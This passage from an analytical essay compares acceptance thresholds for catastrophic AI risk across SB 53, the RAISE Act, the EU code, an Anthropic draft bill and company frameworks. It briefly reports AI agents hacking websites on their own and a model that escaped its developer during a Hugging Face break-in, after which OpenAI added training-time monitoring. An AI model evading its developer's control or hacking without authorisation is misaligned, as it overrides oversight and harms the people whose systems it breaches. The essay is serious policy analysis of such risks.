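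Letting companies count models that their rivals are expected to release would be even worse. Koessler and colleagues write that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

A baseline without AI avoids this, because every release counts towards the same total. Murray and colleagues could still estimate one in 2025 from crime data that mostly predated criminals' widespread use of AI. Estimating it gets harder every year, because ransoms, defences and criminal gangs change for reasons unrelated to AI, and nobody can measure what a year without AI would have been like. A government that wants to limit the total would benefit from agreeing on the baseline soon, while the data are still recent enough to debate.

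## Acceptance thresholds in AI laws and company policies

Governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI models without first agreeing how much harm from them is tolerable. A workable rule has to name a harm, set the highest acceptable probability of that harm, choose something to measure, and specify the consequence if the measurement is too high. California, New York and the European Union now have laws on advanced AI, Anthropic has drafted a bill for the US Congress, and the largest developers have published their own policies. Most of these texts name a harm and a consequence, but none gives a tolerated probability.

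### Fifty people in California

SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, defines a catastrophe more precisely than most company policies do. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The statute requires both the harm and one of these three kinds of conduct, although Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualties and the three kinds of conduct as four alternatives.

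The British criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people sets a limit of one in 5,000 a year, while California's definition requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Suppose three developers each have a model that could contribute to such an incident, with yearly chances of one in 20, one in 2,000 and one in 200,000. British inspectors would call the first two risks intolerable at a chemical plant and the third far below the limit. Under the Californian definition, all three developers could describe their risks as "foreseeable and material". A court might one day hold that one in 200,000 is too small to be "material", but the law doesn't specify a threshold.

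Because the definition has no further threshold above 50 people, it also puts an incident that injures 51 people in the same category as one that kills everybody, whereas an FN limit would require the second to be far rarer. The words "single incident" can also exclude large losses spread across many incidents. If a model helped 10,000 fraudsters steal $200,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the definition's threshold.

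The law sets a better baseline. It excludes risk from information that people can already find in much the same form in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse its model by pointing to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. For information at least, this stops developers from justifying each new model on the grounds that it adds only a little to the risk from models already on sale.

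A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations has to publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds it uses to spot dangerous capabilities, but it chooses the indicators itself. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the fine for a violation can reach $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. This gives companies an incentive to promise little, because a company that commits to strict numbers risks a fine each time it misses one.

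Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Its assessments of models used only inside the company go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them. From 2027, a state department will recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

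### New York and the European Union

The Future of Privacy Forum notes that New York's RAISE Act, as proposed in 2025, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. This is the closest either state came to stating a likelihood, but the phrase is meant to determine who is to blame. It would be alarming as a risk tolerance, because if "probable" means "more likely than not", a 40 percent chance of disaster would be acceptable. New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

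The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires an acceptance threshold more directly. A company can sign the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and must then send the AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. Signatories must set "risk acceptance criteria", which means sorting each serious risk into measurable tiers, leaving a safety margin, and not going ahead with a model whose risk they find unacceptable.

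The company still chooses the acceptable level of risk. It defines the tiers by what a model can do and may add an estimate of the risk, which the code accepts as a number, a cell in a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". Readers will disagree about what "moderate" means as much as readers of the climate reports did about "very unlikely". The code's advantage over SB 53 is that the company has to justify its criteria to a regulator that can compare the answers of all the signatories.

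### Anthropic's bill

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill. The bill uses California's figures but attaches a much heavier consequence to them. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model poses a "foreseeable, imminent" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped its developer's control.

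Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

A missing probability leads to vague paperwork in California, but under this bill it would leave a judge to decide whether to stop a product worth billions without a number to go by. "Imminent" describes when the harm might come, not how likely it is. Suppose evaluators conclude that criminals have a 2 percent chance each month of using a model for an attack that costs over $1 billion. The company's lawyer would cite the 98 percent chance that nothing happens this month. The department's lawyer would point out that, if the monthly chance stays the same, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.98¹², or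 about 22 percent. The bill as reported doesn't specify a period, so both arguments would fit its terms.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This supports one criticism in RBC-Ukraine's *Смерть 50 человек или миллиард убытков*, that the figures leave out problems people already have, such as AI agents hacking websites on their own. The criticism is partly fair, but the test concerns the risk a model poses, not the damage it has done, so an evaluator could treat a small break-in as evidence of a larger danger. The article's other criticism, that developers would pay their own evaluators, is harder to answer. Although the payment could not depend on the result, an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

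Anthropic also has a stake in who can stop a model. In June 2026 the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, and the draft's clause barring other agencies from acting would make another suspension harder. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

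Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive took a different position on that point. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for legislation, and according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026), he wants federal law to be a minimum that states can build on in many areas. He would require a risk assessment before a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and he would let the authorities stop the training or the use if the risk to society is unacceptable. The company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a greatly improved model to improve the next generation.

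Of the five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), only the waiting period includes a number, which is a length of time. The article quotes Amodei's view that the right choices can make the risk "very small", but an official deciding whether a risk is unacceptable would need to know how small.

It's unclear whether any of this will become law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for making risk frameworks compulsory. But Democrats will control Congress from January, while a Republican president who has dismissed calls for regulation stays in office.

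### What the companies have written down

Until legislators act, the thresholds in effect are mostly those in company policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that these policies have much in common, including conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability emerges before the safeguards are ready. They also tend to express thresholds in words rather than probabilities. The company rows in this table describe the versions current in late 2025.

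| Text | Harm | In place of a probability | Indicator | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Developer's choice | Developer must follow its own framework |
| EU code | Serious risks on a large scale | Developer's own criteria | Measurable tiers | Developer does not proceed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Same figures as SB 53 | "Foreseeable, imminent" | Evaluators' findings | A judge may halt the model |
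| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Sufficiently minimized" | High and Critical capabilities | No release without safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" | "Highly unlikely" | Capability thresholds | Stronger safeguards, or a pause in training |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | "Heightened risk" | Critical Capability Levels | Recommended security and possible safeguards |
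| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | "Material and unjustifiable" | Thresholds in the draft, removed from the final version | "May" shut the system down temporarily |

Nearly all the numbers in the table measure severity, but OpenAI also has one for speed. Its threshold for self-improving AI is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A tester could check that at least roughly, but it describes a capability and doesn't indicate how likely harm would be once a model had it.

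OpenAI also works with two sets of rules. It publishes its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it complies with California's law and the EU code, alongside its older *Preparedness Framework*, and it acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's own thresholds are much higher than California's. "Thousands" of victims is at least 40 times as many as 50, and "hundreds of billions" of dollars is at least 200 times as much as one billion. An attack that killed 500 people would cause ten times as many deaths as California's threshold, but would not reach the level of severe harm in the Preparedness Framework.

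*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, is the most thorough assessment of these policies. Reviewers from SaferAI scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One reviewer gave the initial scores for governance, another gave the rest, and two more checked the results. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

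The marks for risk tolerance were far lower. Meta led with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, and almost all the others were below 10. No company stated a tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Hardly any described how they set their tolerance, and only Google DeepMind received any credit for drawing on outside guidance. No company scored above 10 percent for quantifying how well its safeguards against misuse must work, and none showed that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below a stated limit.

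If anything, the scoring was generous. Meta earned 75 percent on one criterion for describing in words the catastrophic outcomes "we must strive to prevent", but that description doesn't specify what probability of those outcomes the company would accept. Google DeepMind called its levels for misaligned models exploratory and said outright that it attached no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" to them.

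SaferAI has an interest in the result because it wrote the framework behind the criteria and helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its policy. The reviewers publish their reasoning for all 780 marks, so readers can check for bias. A more serious limitation is that they marked only documents, so a careful company with a thin policy scores badly, and a company can score well with thresholds that are much too loose. Six of the companies that promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing to mark, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had never promised one.

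### Rules rewritten as models approached them

Suppose a town council requires the brake pads on its bus to be at least 4 millimetres thick, then lowers the minimum to 3 when the pads wear down to 4. The council may have learned that its model was too cautious, or it may just want to keep the bus running. If it had published its tolerated level of one fatal failure in 1,000 years, passengers could tell which by checking whether 3 millimetres still meets that level. AI companies have now revised their rules at a similar point, but there is no tolerated level to check the revisions against.

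Anthropic's policy used to include a pledge to pause training more capable models if the company lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version that dropped this pledge and was built around regular risk reports. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

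That argument is often right about the effect of one company acting alone, but every rival can make the same argument, as with safeguards. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so the condition for a pause is not met exactly when a pause by all of them would do the most good.

The change was also less sudden than it looked, since the earlier version already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that such clauses tie safety to what the industry is doing.

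In November 2026, after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve the model's security and alignment. It said it would wait longer if the improvements fell short. But without the pledge, outsiders had no rule for predicting the delay or judging when it should end. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. A threshold is supposed to specify what evidence would change his mind.

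OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dates from December 2023 and that the company said it no longer fitted the systems it was building. The announcement followed July's break-in at Hugging Face and the warning that Astra might be Critical.

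The break-in is a good reason to rewrite the framework, which required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. No OpenAI model had that rating in July. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now runs software that checks the most capable models' activity during training. The software is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes and uses about 20 percent extra computing power. OpenAI is not obviously lowering its standards, given how much computing power it now devotes to monitoring.

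Announcing new rules just as a model approaches the top of the old ones also raises doubt about whether the model would have passed. OpenAI did apply the old rules first, when it rated Astra Critical. But it is disputed who now assesses its models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still exists.

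OpenAI appears not to have published a rewritten framework by the end of November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, describes parts of a new approach. A model now has to pass a safety review to move from research to staff use and from there to public use. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Judging whether such an argument succeeds requires a written acceptance threshold that defines "safe enough". Once the new framework appears, SB 53 will require OpenAI to publish a justification for any material change, but the law doesn't require anyone to agree with that justification.

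### Who should set the level

Khlaaf and West think AI companies should never have had the power to define safety. In their view, nuclear and defence engineers had already established how much risk to human life a society will tolerate. In what Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism", AI developers replaced those standards with vague terms of their own, which let them lower safety requirements.

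The charge is strongest where an older standard applies. Limits on failure already exist for systems that help to select military targets or run a power station, so an AI developer that offers a score on its own test instead is asking for an exemption. The charge is weaker for dangers such as an amateur building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, because no authority had set a limit that companies could lower. Companies set their own limits there, and the complaint is that they did so without asking anyone.

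In an interview broadcast in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few company leaders, himself included, making such decisions (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He assumes that careful work can reduce the risk to a level society would accept. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's best practice badly inadequate. If Zvi is right, who sets the limit matters less, because no developer could meet a reasonable one.

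Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders draw a similar conclusion and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. A ban sets the tolerated probability at zero, so no one has to estimate probabilities. But a ban on superintelligence is harder to enforce than the British ban on 2-naphthylamine, because an inspector can identify a chemical, while someone has to decide which test result shows that a model is too powerful. That test result would be another capability threshold, with the same uncertainty as the existing ones.

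Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend thresholds for eight kinds of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption. They advise governments and companies to set "good, not perfect" thresholds soon, while data are still scarce. This breadth is useful because company policies mostly cover two to four kinds of risk and rarely explain why they leave out the rest. It also makes it harder to avoid the question of who has the authority to set each threshold. Biologists can advise on how much a model would help someone planning a poisoning, but they have no special standing to say how much discrimination is intolerable.

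That is an argument for involving the public. In older fields, such as the cases of the Dutch dikes and Canvey Island, analysts supplied the estimates and politicians made the choice. For AI, a panel of citizens could hear evidence and choose between options, such as releasing a model now or after a year of further tests, with the estimated harms and benefits of each. Surveys show that people want far more caution than they expect to get, but survey respondents have no time to question the estimates. A legislature would still have to adopt the panel's choice. A limit adopted by California or Congress would also cover models used all over the world, mostly by people who have no vote in either place.

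One argument for leaving the levels flexible is that the science is young. OpenAI's framework was out of date in under three years. If Congress had written the framework's thresholds into law in 2023, companies might still be testing for the wrong things, and changing a statute takes longer than training a model. In 2024, American nuclear commissioners gave a similar reason for keeping their health goals out of the binding rules for new reactors. SaferAI's reviewers mark companies down for phrases such as "may consider", but they accept that such discretion may be pragmatic while so much is uncertain.

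This argument supports flexible indicators but gives little reason to leave the tolerance unstated. Tests go out of date as models change, but the chance of 50 deaths that people will accept doesn't depend on which test is current. The American nuclear goal, for example, has stayed at 0.1 percent since 1986 while the methods for checking it improved. The tolerance may still have to change as the benefits of AI or the alternatives to it become clearer, as Fischhoff would expect. A legislature can allow for that by scheduling the next review in advance, so that nobody renegotiates the tolerance just after a model exceeds it.

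As a first step, SB 53 would need only to require each large developer to state the yearly chance of a catastrophe in California that it would accept from its models. The first answers would be rough, and company lawyers would strongly object because a published figure reads like permission to kill people. The nuclear commissioners had the same concern but published their goals anyway. If one developer wrote "one in 100" and another "one in 100,000", legislators would at least learn that the two had been using the same words for risks that differ by a factor of a thousand.
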